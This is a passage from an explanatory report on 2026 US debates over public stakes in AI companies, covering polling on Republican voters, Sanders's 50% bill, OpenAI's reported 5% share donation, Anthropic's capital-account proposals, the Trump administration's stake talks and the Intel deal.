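|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 55% | 52% | 59% | 58% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 70% | 61% | 78% | 73% |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 74% | 59% | 88% | 80% |
| The people leading AI do not represent my interests | 47% | 35% | 54% | 54% |
| Very concerned about AI | 38% | 28% | 49% | 42% |

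Most Republicans share Bannon's worry about jobs and want more regulation than they are getting from a president of their own party, but they were less worried than Democrats on every question. Only about a third agreed that the people leading AI do not represent their interests, the complaint closest to Bannon's attacks on the "oligarchs", while 56% said they did not know enough to judge.

Quinnipiac's 55% does not establish a settled majority against AI, because its question on harm offered no middle answer. In June the polling company Verasight asked whether AI companies do more good or more harm and let people choose "about equal". That answer drew 37%, and another 37% chose more harm, according to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). The two results are not strictly comparable, because Verasight's question was about the companies.

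Other surveys suggest that the headline "MAGA hates AI" is too strong. In an Axios Harris Poll published in May (Axios, 2026), 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Fewer Republicans (32%) than Democrats (40%) expected AI to harm their careers and wages. Axios thought Trump's enthusiasm for AI might be reassuring some of his supporters.

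Republicans do not seem to be turning on Trump over AI either. An online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, *Trump and AI* (2026), found that 77% of Republicans approved of him as president but only 40% approved of his AI policy, while 42% were not sure and 18% disapproved. In the same poll, 73% of Republicans said safety mattered more than innovation in AI, but only 28% thought Trump had the same priority. That gap looks like an opportunity for Bannon, though most Republicans had not yet held it against Trump.

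The demand in the May letter has solid support among Republican voters. In a June survey by the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats favored a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. In a Verasight survey, 80% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats favored a stronger power, letting the government block a system that it finds to pose a risk. Support for these powers does not imply support for the government, or anyone else, taking half of the stock.

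### How Republicans see public ownership

Verasight ran the only one of these polls that asked voters of both parties directly about a 50% stake in AI companies. It surveyed 1,690 adults online on June 18 and 19, just as Sanders introduced his bill, and split them at random into two groups. It told 849 of them that "a Senator" had proposed a law requiring AI companies to hand half of their shares to "a fund owned by the American public". The other 841 read the same description with Sanders's name in it. Support was 69% without the name and 64% with it.

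In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans supported the version that did not name Sanders. When his name appeared, Republican support fell to 48%. Verasight does not give the number of Republicans in each group. If each group had about 300, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about nine points, so the 11-point fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

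These numbers are better for Bannon than the silence of other populists would suggest, but the question was easy to say yes to. It did not mention the government, a tax, or the commission that would vote the shares, and it gave no argument against the plan. It also had no "I'm not sure" option. In the same survey, 35% chose that answer when Verasight asked who should have the final say in AI safety disputes, so many people would probably have chosen it for a stock transfer they had just heard of. Among all those who read the anonymous version, only 21% supported it strongly and 48% "somewhat".

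Support may well fall once people hear the arguments against it. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) tested 79 economic policies by giving people a short argument for and against each one before they chose. Job training and other labor policies did significantly better than the group of policies that included public ownership. CSAIP, which develops policies for sharing the gains from AI, did not break down the results by party in its summary.

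State ownership in general also gets less support in polls. In August 2025, only 23% of voters thought it appropriate for the government to take significant ownership of a private company, according to Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025). CNBC headlined its July 2026 poll "Voters wary of government ownership in companies", as listed in Opinion Today's *July 21, 2026* (2026). "A fund owned by the American public" sounds friendlier than "government ownership", although a government commission would run the fund under Sanders's bill.

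On the left, People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) cited the Verasight survey in calling Sanders's plan "incredibly popular across the political spectrum." That description is hard to reconcile with the 48% figure for Republicans. The same article reported a September poll in which far more people supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it, but the poll included only Democratic voters.

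No pollster appears to have asked about Bannon's version, in which citizens would hold the shares themselves. These surveys also do not separate Trump's most committed supporters from other Republicans, and no published focus group seems to have asked those supporters about the subject. Many Republicans will accept a public stake when it is described favorably, but there is no evidence yet that MAGA voters were asking for one.

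Republican voters' view of public ownership may depend heavily on who proposes it. On August 22, 2025, as Trump announced that the government would take 10% of the chipmaker Intel, Plymouth Union Public Research asked voters about the deal. It found 83% of Republicans in favor and 51% of Democrats against, although Sanders supported it, according to The Washington Times (2025). Republican voters were willing to set aside their party's traditional dislike of state ownership for Trump. But that deal covered a tenth of one struggling company, while Bannon wants half the stock of the most valuable companies in the AI industry.

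## OpenAI's offer of donated shares, and how other AI companies responded

Sam Altman argued for public ownership of company shares years before he took the idea to Trump. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, he proposed an annual tax, payable in shares to a national fund, of 2.5% of the market value of every company above a certain valuation. Gardels recalled that plan in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* when OpenAI returned to the subject in April 2026.

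Altman's 2021 tax plan would have been compulsory for companies, like Sanders's bill and unlike anything OpenAI has offered since. If the fund kept all of its shares, it would own 2.5% of a company after one year, about 5% after two, 22% after ten and just over half after 28. By 2026 Altman was suggesting a single voluntary gift of 5%, from AI companies only, which is about what his earlier tax would have collected in two years.

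### The private pitch

Two people told NOTUS that Altman raised the idea with Trump in early 2025 and periodically returned to it with senior officials. Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* says that CNBC's source also dated the talks to 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times had confirmed that Altman was pitching government ownership well before Sanders announced his plan. The Next Web dated the first approach to early 2026, probably by mistake, since the same article says the deal had been under discussion for more than a year.

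All these accounts come from anonymous sources, and they leave out how large a stake Altman first had in mind and whether the shares would carry voting rights. The companies would voluntarily give up the shares, and one person told NOTUS that the returns might pay for a dividend to every American household. When NOTUS asked OpenAI about the talks, a spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied them and pointed to the company's April paper.

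### What the April paper commits OpenAI to

The paper commits OpenAI to very little. It is 13 pages long, and only one short passage covers its proposal for a Public Wealth Fund. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". OpenAI argued that people with no money in the financial markets would otherwise miss out on the growth. Gardels, who co-founded the Berggruen Institute and is sympathetic to the proposal, supported this by pointing out that the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of all equities. If AI moves income from wages to profits, as he expects, most people will earn less without sharing in the profits.

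OpenAI left the question of who would pay for the fund to later talks between policymakers and AI companies. It did not offer any of its own shares, suggest a percentage or set a date. The Decoder pointed out in April that the plan included no way to finance the fund. Some later reports made the plan sound more definite than it was. In June Semafor described a fund of "donated equity", and in July The Next Web wrote that the paper had proposed pooling equity donated by AI companies. The paper's passage on the fund does not mention donations, and its wording would also allow for a tax or government borrowing.

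OpenAI called its ideas "early and exploratory" and made firm promises only about discussing them. It would collect feedback, open a workshop in Washington in May, and start a pilot program to support fellowships and research. The program would offer grants of up to $100,000 each and up to $1 million in API credits, which let outside developers and researchers use OpenAI's models for free. By June 9 OpenAI had received more than 400 responses, stopped accepting new ones and begun reviewing possible grant recipients.

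Eryk Salvaggio, writing in Tech Policy Press, called the paper a "policymercial", meaning marketing copy presented as policy. He cited a section on helping workers start companies with AI, which gave the government no role and read to him like a product pitch. The criticism applies less to the wealth fund, which would need a law and a public body to run it, although OpenAI left out the only part of that proposal that would cost the company anything.

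### Combining Alaska's fund with Trump Accounts

A person familiar with the talks told Semafor that Altman had pictured a hybrid of the Alaska Permanent Fund and Trump Accounts. The Alaska fund pays residents a yearly dividend without giving them shares they can sell, while a child with a Trump Account owns the investments but generally cannot withdraw the money before turning 18.

A national fund could combine them by holding the AI companies' shares and paying part of its income into the children's accounts. The fund could not put OpenAI shares directly into the accounts, because the 2025 law allows only broad, low-cost funds of American shares in them during childhood. Congress could change that rule, but children's savings would then depend on a handful of companies.

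The accounts would also miss most of the people who worry about losing their jobs to AI, because those people are adults. Altman's 2021 plan would have given every adult citizen cash and shares each year. Noema's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around* quotes him as saying that he would want "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates" for himself. Trump Accounts alone would not give a 45-year-old call center worker that share, so the hybrid would have to rely mainly on its Alaskan half to reach such workers.

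### The hour with Sanders

Early in the week of Sanders's announcement, Altman visited the site of a huge data center in Michigan with Governor Gretchen Whitmer. He then flew to Washington and asked to see Sanders. People familiar with the conversation told Cappelletti and Kim that Altman could not support 50% but wanted to work with Sanders to promote the general idea of public equity.

Sanders pressed for the full 50%, not just agreement on the general idea, and objected to the AI industry's growing spending on elections. His spokesman, Jeremy Slevin, said afterwards that Altman "did not commit to any of those". Altman called the conversation "great" and said the two men "obviously don't agree on everything".

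Sanders and Altman agreed that the public should own some shares in AI companies but on little else, so Semafor overstated the similarity when it described Sanders as having endorsed "a similar proposal" to Altman's. A 5% stake would carry at most 5% of the votes at a company with ordinary shares, which is almost none of the control Sanders was asking for.

Altman still had a practical reason to seek out Sanders. Axios later reported that a deal with the AI companies would probably require an act of Congress, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which means support from both parties. During the same visit, Altman met congressional leaders of both parties and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser. If he was trying to build a coalition for a small stake, it made sense to meet the best-known supporter of a large one.

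### Five percent from every leading company

In early June, the only figures for a voluntary stake came from unnamed people in the industry. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that industry advocates had "kicked around" stakes of 1% to 5%, and Nolan gave the same range. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, such a stake would be worth about $8.5 billion to $42.6 billion.

The Financial Times reported the top of this range on July 2, citing two people familiar with the talks. Altman had proposed that every leading American AI developer give 5% of its equity to a fund modeled on Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware. The talks were still conceptual, and neither OpenAI nor the White House had confirmed the terms on the record.

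Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, calculated that a 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth $48.25 billion. Together with OpenAI's 5%, that would come to about $91 billion. OpenAI reportedly hopes its IPO will value it at $1 trillion, which would raise the value of its 5% to $50 billion.

OpenAI's existing shareholders would bear the cost of what the reports call a donation from the company. If OpenAI issued new shares to the government, each existing shareholder's percentage would fall by a twentieth. The largest losers would include the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company and owns 26% of it. Its stake would shrink to 24.7%, a loss of about $11 billion at the March valuation. Roughly a quarter of the gift to the public would therefore come from a charity whose purpose is already to make AI benefit humanity.

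The Next Web noted that the two sides would also have to decide what voting rights the new shares would carry and whether to renegotiate the Foundation's control. The Foundation currently appoints the company's directors, so even voting shares would give Washington little say over the board. That arrangement might suit OpenAI well, and it would make the stake nearly passive, whatever its formal terms.

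The requirement that every company give the same percentage matters a great deal to OpenAI because, if it gave 5% alone, its investors would bear a cost that Anthropic's and Google's did not, and it could find it slightly harder to raise money. But the requirement also makes OpenAI's offer depend on its competitors' consent, and it is unclear from the reports whether OpenAI would go ahead without them.

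### Why OpenAI would give shares away

According to the people who spoke to the Financial Times, Altman says a financial interest in OpenAI is the best way to let the public share in the gains from AI. His 2021 essay is good evidence that he means it, since he published it before ChatGPT existed, when OpenAI had far less to gain in Washington. But the essay does not explain why he replaced the compulsory yearly tax he proposed in it with a voluntary gift that would cost OpenAI much less.

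Some investors whose stakes would be diluted by the donation told Axios that the offer seemed like a PR stunt, meant to make the public feel included in the boom just as the technology threatened their jobs. One person who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win favor with the administration. These investors had a financial interest in opposing the plan, but they also knew the industry well and had no obvious reason to invent a cynical motive.

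The companies were certainly aware of public hostility. Someone had attacked Altman's home in April, and during his June visit to Washington he told reporters that people could like using AI and still "have anxiety about what it's going to do for the future". Nolan tied the offer to OpenAI's IPO, reportedly planned for as early as September. The timing fits her explanation for the April paper and the July figure, but not for the first pitch in early 2025, when OpenAI had not yet finished the restructuring that turned its business into a more conventional company. The IPO probably made Altman push harder for an idea he already had.

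The evidence that OpenAI wanted lighter regulation is also mostly about timing, though it is somewhat stronger. According to Nolan, Altman brought up the stake in June as part of broader talks with officials about AI regulation. Tom's Hardware noted that the 5% report appeared days after Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. The White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely, and Altman had said the process wasn't quite "optimal". On July 1, the day before the report, he proposed an American-led international forum to set AI standards. Axios suggested the forum might let the government invest without regulating so heavily.

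Goldman (2026) reported in April that some critics regarded OpenAI's policy ideas as cover for "regulatory nihilism". But nobody has reported that Altman asked for weaker rules in return for the donated shares. There were hardly any federal rules to weaken in early 2025, because Trump had just revoked Biden's order on AI safety. OpenAI did, however, ask the White House that March for protection from state AI laws. Companies could also get relief without giving up equity. The Commerce Department lifted export controls on an Anthropic model on July 1, although Anthropic was reportedly not discussing a stake.

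Sanders saw the offer of a small stake as a way to head off his proposal for a much larger one. Altman cannot have had that aim at first, since he went to Trump more than a year before Sanders announced his plan. But he asked to meet Sanders within days of the announcement, and the 5% figure became public two weeks after Sanders introduced his bill. NOTUS found that technology companies strongly opposed a 50% stake but were eager to win over a skeptical public, and donating a small stake would help them both resist the larger one and gain public support.

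As a defense, though, the offer has a weakness, because once OpenAI accepts that the public should own part of the company, it can argue only about how much. Sanders treated the April paper as such a concession in his opinion piece. A company that mainly feared losing half of its shares might have been wiser to reject public ownership altogether, as David Sacks did.

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic may also want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that owned shares in a failing company would have one more reason to rescue it. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had already suggested that the government might guarantee borrowing for AI infrastructure. She quickly withdrew the remark, and Altman said that the company did not want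 guarantees for its data centers. The episode makes Zuckerman's suspicion reasonable, but it does not show that the offer of shares had anything to do with a bailout.

Some critics thought a company with purely generous motives would have asked to pay more tax instead. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, responded to the report by writing "JUST. TAX. THEM." A permanent 5% stake in a profitable company works much like a 5% tax on all its future payments to shareholders. Shares have the advantage that a company can hand them over immediately, even while it is losing money. But Congress can raise a tax rate if profits turn out to be enormous, whereas a company that has donated 5% would expect not to be asked for more.

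### Anthropic's accounts and funds

Anthropic had written about public ownership before Trump brought it up, but it was not offering its own shares. A person familiar with the matter told NOTUS that the company was not talking to the administration about equity. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported that Trump's remarks on Air Force One had surprised Anthropic.

In his New York Times opinion piece, Sanders nevertheless listed Anthropic among the companies that had endorsed his idea, because it had proposed "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I." The phrase comes from a list of possible economic policies that Anthropic published in October 2025. The list included the funds, alongside new kinds of tax, as measures for a future in which AI disrupts the economy very quickly. That is much weaker than endorsing a fund now, and Anthropic did not mention a 50% stake in the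 list.

By July 2026 Anthropic had gone further. Axios reported that the company had argued in a recent paper for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs AI could disrupt. The accounts would hold investments in each person's name. This is a form of pre-distribution, which Vance also preferred to cash.

Axios treated Anthropic's accounts as similar to OpenAI's plan. Both would spread ownership to people who have none, but an important difference is that Anthropic's would give priority to workers whose jobs are exposed to AI. Under an equal dividend, a surgeon and a translator receive the same check, even if AI has raised the surgeon's income and wiped out the translator's. Anthropic's accounts could pay the translator more, or pay her first. Someone would have to decide which jobs count as exposed, though, which would be difficult and would invite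 lobbying from professions.

A capital account can also hold any kind of investment, so the government could fill it with index funds bought with tax revenue, without owning any shares of Anthropic. The company might well have hesitated to make the government a shareholder, because it had fought the Pentagon over the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the administration had restricted exports of one of those models.

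### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The Financial Times named Google, Meta and Anthropic as companies that might join OpenAI's plan. None of the three had commented publicly when The Next Web published its account on July 2, and none had indicated that it would take part, according to Tom's Hardware.

Google and Meta had plausible reasons to stay quiet. Both earn most of their money from advertising, and donating 5% of their equity would give away 5% of that business too. Google's parent, Alphabet, reached a value of $4 trillion in January 2026, and 5% of that is $200 billion, nearly five times the value of the shares OpenAI offered. Sanders's bill, by contrast, would separate the AI business from the rest of the company first. Google and Meta also had less need to build goodwill before an IPO, because they went public years ago.

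Microsoft was not among the companies named as possible participants, even though it sells AI services on a large scale. As a shareholder, it would still bear part of the cost of OpenAI's gift. It owned about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, and if it still held that much, a 5% gift would cost it around $11.5 billion. If Microsoft also gave away 5% of its own equity, its shareholders would pay twice for the part of its value that consists of OpenAI stock.

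Elon Musk's xAI was also missing from the list. Sanders cited Musk in his opinion piece as another supporter of sharing AI's wealth, and Musk has often predicted a "universal high income" in a world where machines do most of the work. But a government can pay people an income without owning any part of xAI, so these statements are poor evidence that Musk would give up shares. Since xAI is now part of SpaceX, a gift of shares would also include part of the rocket and satellite businesses, unless SpaceX first split off its AI work.

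Smaller companies worried instead about competition. David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud computing network io.net, called a government stake a "troubling milestone" because it would give one AI company an official endorsement while other developers struggled to afford computing power. Sherman was not neutral, since io.net competes with the large cloud providers. His objection is strongest if only OpenAI gives shares. If every leading company gave the same percentage, none would gain an advantage over the others, but all might gain one over start-ups too small to be asked for shares.

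### Karp's warning

Palantir sells data analysis software to the American government and armed forces. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, argued that OpenAI's 5% would look modest beside Sanders's plan and that the leading AI companies would be fully nationalized whichever version won first, The Next Web reported.

Karp's first point is correct, since Sanders wants ten times as much. His prediction of nationalization is much harder to support. In July, Sanders's bill had no cosponsors, Republicans controlled Congress, and the administration was discussing gifts of a few percent. Karp may be right in the long run if AI becomes so important to the military that the government insists on controlling it, but that could happen whether or not the public owns shares. Other executives who believe him might conclude that a small gift like OpenAI's would delay nationalization, or that it would make the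 next demand easier.

### What OpenAI had given by December

By early December 2026, OpenAI was not known to have transferred any shares to the government, signed an agreement or made a binding pledge. The 5% stake was still a proposal that anonymous sources had described to a newspaper. It had no timetable, and no other company was willing to match it. OpenAI's public commitments were still the ones it had made in April. The $1 million in API credits was small compared with the proposed stake, which was worth more than $40 billion.

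The draft S-1 that OpenAI submitted in June was confidential, so it could not show how serious the offer was. A public version would be a much better test, because securities law would require OpenAI to tell IPO investors about a firm commitment to give away 5% of the company. If the filing left the gift out, investors could reasonably assume that no such commitment existed.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has also shown interest in researching public wealth funds. Its *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* listed funds like Norway's and Alaska's among the proposals "worth studying and exploring through pilots". The foundation was still asking how such schemes would raise their money, who would run them and what risks they might create, although Altman had been discussing a government stake with Trump's officials since early 2025.

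## The Trump administration's discussions of a government stake

By early December 2026, the Trump administration had not announced a stake in any developer of AI models, although it had been discussing the idea with OpenAI for well over a year. Most of the evidence about those talks comes from anonymous sources. Much of the rest comes from Trump, who made the talks sound broader and more advanced than others involved did.

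### Who confirmed the talks

NOTUS based its June 4 story on three anonymous sources. It could not establish how far the talks had gone, and several people warned that they might come to nothing. The sources also saw no clear legal way for a company to hand shares to the government.

Other newsrooms soon found their own sources. SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026) summarized a CNBC report that OpenAI would donate shares to finance an investment vehicle for the public. The Miami Herald carried a similar account from one anonymous person, who said other AI companies would also donate shares.

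Together with the confirmations in the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, these accounts make OpenAI's part in the talks fairly certain. The evidence that officials were negotiating with the rest of the industry is much weaker. The Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) cites four people who said Trump's June 5 remarks surprised some of the leading companies. One of them guessed that Trump had had "one conversation with one guy" and exaggerated it. None of these reports names a second company that discussed giving up its own shares, so NOTUS's headline about "AI Giants" may make long talks with one company sound like a negotiation with the industry.

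### What Trump said on June 5

Many reports quoted Trump's remarks on Air Force One without the questions that prompted them. In Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), a reporter raised the subject by asking whether he was considering government stakes in AI companies. Trump talked about the profit on the government's Intel shares and did not say yes or no. The conversation moved on to basketball, oil and Iran before another reporter asked whether he had spoken to Altman about equity stakes.

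Trump spoke of giving "pieces" to the public only after that. He said he had talked to "all of them" and that the companies would probably come to the White House the following week. When someone asked which companies, he said "all the big ones". A reporter then suggested Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Elon Musk, and Trump answered, "All of them."

Intel was the only company that Trump himself named in connection with stakes. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) wrongly reported that he had named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The name xAI does not appear in the transcript, since the reporter mentioned its parent, SpaceX. A note in the official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters Aboard Air Force One* (2026), also says that "a reporter referred" to Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario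 Amodei.

A reporter listed the three companies and Trump agreed, which is much weaker evidence that he was negotiating with them than if he had named them himself. His claim to have spoken to everyone is also hard to reconcile with the reports that Anthropic was not discussing equity.

Trump committed to very little else. Asked whether Americans would receive dividends, he said "We'll see", though he thought a partnership would make them rich. When a reporter brought up Sanders's 50% figure, he neither accepted nor rejected it and said he had been talking about the idea "for the last year". That timing fits the reports of Altman's pitch in early 2025 better than his claim about the other companies does.

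### Bessent's accounts and Lutnick's fund

Trump's officials had meanwhile begun to consider where any shares would go. Bessent wanted to use them to seed Trump Accounts, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, according to *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) in Semafor. The companies could give the same shares under either plan, but the plans would give ownership and voting rights to very different holders.

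The donated shares could seed the accounts in two ways. The Treasury could sell the shares and deposit the cash, and the accounts would invest it in ordinary index funds. Private investors would then own the AI shares and vote them. Alternatively, Congress could let the accounts hold a special fund of AI shares. Each child would own a small part of the fund, and the fund's manager, probably a private investment firm, would normally vote the shares. In either case, the government would have little say over the companies, and a later administration would struggle to take the money back from millions of families.

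If OpenAI and Anthropic go public and join the broad indexes that Trump Accounts follow, children with these accounts will own some of the companies' stock even without the donated shares in Bessent's plan. Donations would increase the amount they own.

Under Lutnick's plan, the fund would be the shareholder. Its managers would vote the shares unless the government gave up that right, and whoever appointed the managers would have some influence over every company in the fund. Mueller's sources did not describe how Lutnick would run the fund. The Commerce Department's deal with Intel suggests he might accept a nearly passive stake, though a later Commerce secretary could ask for more control.

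| | Trump Accounts (Bessent) | Sovereign wealth fund (Lutnick) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Individual children, through their accounts | The federal government |
| Votes | Private investors or a fund manager | The fund's managers, unless the government gives up its votes |
| Use of the returns | The account holder's choice, generally from age 18 | A dividend, public spending or reinvestment, depending on the law |
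| Adults | Mostly left out | Could benefit |

Bessent and Lutnick each favored a plan close to his own department's work. The Treasury is responsible for Trump Accounts, while Lutnick had negotiated many of the government's stakes in other companies. They had also been on different sides over AI before. Bessent had weighed in heavily on Trump's June order for voluntary model reviews, according to Mueller. Officials then told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in Lutnick's department, to stop similar work. The disagreement over the shares may therefore have been partly about who would run the project.

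Neither had won by June 17. On July 2 Axios still wrote that the shares might go into Trump Accounts "or some other vehicle", and no later report shows a decision.

### The fund Trump ordered in 2025

Lutnick's preference revived part of an older plan. On February 3, 2025, Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce secretaries to draw up a plan within 90 days for a national sovereign wealth fund, including how to finance it, what it would invest in and who would govern it. Trump suggested the fund might hold a stake in TikTok, so he was already thinking of it as an owner of technology companies.

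Mueller reported that officials dropped the broader idea later that year because of concerns about the national debt. The American government, unlike Norway's, spends far more than it collects, so it would have to borrow to buy shares. If the shares earned less than the interest on the loans, taxpayers would lose money.

Donated shares would carry the same risk that worried officials in 2025, even though the government would pay nothing for them. It could sell the shares at any time and borrow less. A government in debt that kept $40 billion of OpenAI stock would therefore in effect be borrowing $40 billion to invest in the company, though that might be a good investment.

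Another possible place for the shares was a "national and economic security fund" that Lutnick had discussed, which would hold the investments Japan and South Korea had promised in trade deals with Trump. Mueller did not report that Lutnick planned to put AI shares there, and a fund for industrial projects would be an odd choice for paying a dividend to households.

### The Intel deal

Trump's model for a government stake was his deal with Intel. On August 22, 2025, the company agreed to sell the government about 433 million shares, roughly 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 each. Intel's shares closed that day at $24.80, so the government paid about 17% less than the market price for a stake worth $10.7 billion. That probably explains why Engadget put the deal at nearly $9 billion while *Trump's new corporate playbook* (Estrada, 2026) put it at about $10 billion.

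The government paid for the stake with money it had already committed to Intel. Of this, $5.7 billion was grants that Intel had won but not yet received under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to bring chipmaking back to America. The other $3.2 billion came from a program to make secure chips for the military. Intel had expected to receive all this money without giving up any shares. The government was to get some of the shares only as Intel received the military payments, which may be why the Miami Herald wrote of a stake of "as much as 10%".

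The terms made the stake nearly passive. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. It also received a five-year right to buy another 5% at $20 a share, but only if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business fell below 51%. That condition discouraged Intel from selling its factories but gave officials no vote on a sale.

Intel agreed to the deal under heavy pressure. Two weeks earlier, Trump had publicly demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Tan went to see Trump, who liked him. As Estrada points out, Trump also had leverage because Intel was still waiting for its grants. On Air Force One, Trump recalled telling the company "we'll help you, but you have to give us 10 percent". An AI company might therefore have doubted this White House if it called a stake "voluntary".

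### What the Intel shares were worth

Intel's stock price rose sharply after the deal. Trump later wished he had asked for more than 10%, according to *An hour in the Oval Office with the CEO-in-Chief, President Trump* (Shontell, 2026), an interview that Fortune published in May.

Trump's estimates of the profit seem high. On June 5 he said that the country had made about $50 billion. The day before, NOTUS had reported that the stock was up fourfold since the government's purchase. That would mean a profit of $27 billion if the rise is measured from the price the government paid, or $34 billion if it is measured from the market price on the day of the purchase. A profit of $50 billion on 433 million shares would require a share price of about $136, more than six times what the government paid. Trump raised his estimate to "60 or $70 billion" in a CNBC interview on July 2, according to Senate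 Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026).

He also told CNBC that the government had made "zero investment". This is partly right, since the $8.9 billion was going to Intel anyway and taxpayers would otherwise have received no shares for it. But the government won't realize the profit until it sells its shares, and a large sale could lower their price.

Intel is also the most favorable example of the policy. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration considered taking over Spirit Airlines earlier in 2026, but the two sides could not agree and the airline closed. Had they agreed, Trump might have had a large loss as well as his gain on Intel. Estrada also cites Shontell's warning that most venture investments fail.

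The Intel deal would be hard to repeat with OpenAI or Anthropic. The government bought into Intel when the shares were cheap and the company needed help, but 10% of OpenAI would cost $85 billion at its March valuation, nearly ten times the price of the Intel stake. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, made this point to Mueller. OpenAI also had no large unpaid grant that officials could convert into shares. They would have to rely on a gift, some other kind of pressure, or Congress.

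### Quantum computing and the number of stakes

Few companies could offer the government as good a deal as Intel had, but officials kept using grants to obtain shares. In the weeks before Trump's June remarks, the Commerce Department agreed to give nine quantum computing companies $2.013 billion in exchange for shares. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do some calculations much faster. According to SiliconANGLE, the companies included IBM and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, in which the government would reportedly get a stake of about 1%.

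Unlike Intel, IBM was not in distress, so the policy had spread well beyond rescues. It still followed the pattern Axios described, in which the government took shares in return for federal money that was meant to come without "ownership strings". The quantum companies were at least receiving money for their shares, whereas the AI companies would give theirs away under the plan that officials discussed with OpenAI.

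Counts of the government's stakes range from 10 to about 20, mostly because definitions differ. In early June NOTUS counted direct investments in "at least 10 companies", while the Miami Herald counted nearly a dozen. Adding all nine quantum companies to either figure gives about 20. A cautious journalist might leave them out, because an agreement to issue a grant is not yet a completed share purchase.

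Other deals are also hard to classify. The government holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto certain decisions but gives it no part of the profits. Its deal with the mining company Lithium Americas gave it warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. Some deals involve a parent company and a joint venture, which could count as one stake or two. None of the companies on these lists was a leading developer of AI models.

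### Whether Trump was acting as a dealmaker

Axios attributed Trump's interest in AI companies more to this history than to populism. It calculated that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and noted that the government would then profit from helping the company grow. That would fit Trump's existing policy of regulating AI lightly. Axios also warned populists against celebrating the departure of White House AI advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, since neither had left over policy.

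Trump's answers mostly support Axios. When asked about stakes in AI companies on June 5 and July 2, he described his profit on Intel. On the plane he added, "I should be a stockbroker." He did not say in either exchange that the companies owed the public something for using its writing or that a few executives had too much power, which are the kinds of complaints Bannon and Sanders start from.

Trump also gave a reason other than profit, telling reporters that if Americans benefited from AI, "they're going to like it better". He linked this to keeping America's lead over China. Axios had noted this motive in its first report on the remarks. Trump may have seen the shares mainly as a way to make an unpopular industry more popular. A small stake could do that nearly as well as a large one, provided people noticed it. This would explain why he praised the partnership warmly without ever discussing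 its size.

### The meeting that Trump promised

The companies did not come to the White House the following week. On June 9 the Washington Examiner, citing people in the industry and White House officials, reported that nobody had scheduled a meeting. A former Trump aide told the paper not to take Trump's remarks too seriously, because he often announced things to make them happen. The aide called the remarks an "opening move" and predicted that the executives would eventually come, since Trump could otherwise "turn off the money".

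Trump repeated the promise the next day. He said he would meet "the top 12 or 15 executives very shortly" to discuss giving something back to the public, and that he expected them to agree, according to Reuters' *Trump says he thinks AI companies will agree to 'giving back'* (2026). Mueller reported a week later that executives at Microsoft and Meta were already responding coldly to the idea. One lobbyist doubted that even the companies that had spoken favorably of it would make a real effort.

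On June 17 Trump had lunch at the G7 summit in France with Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google and Alexandr Wang of Meta. Bessent and Lutnick also attended, as did other world leaders and executives from France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported that the subject was an American-led effort to coordinate global AI standards. With foreign leaders and companies present, it would have been an awkward place to negotiate giving shares to the American public.

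On August 4, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others also took part in a White House review of a framework for evaluating AI models, which officials refused to publish (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Somebody may have raised public shares privately on either occasion, but no outlet appears to have reported the meeting Trump described in June, where the leading companies would discuss together what they would give back.

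### The export controls on Anthropic

One reason for the delay may have been a dispute that the administration started with Anthropic a week after Trump's remarks. On June 12, it imposed export controls on the company's newest models, Mythos and a publicly available version called Fable. Trump put Lutnick in charge of the dispute. On June 15, senior Anthropic officials met Chris Fall, who ran the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and two other officials to discuss the controls.

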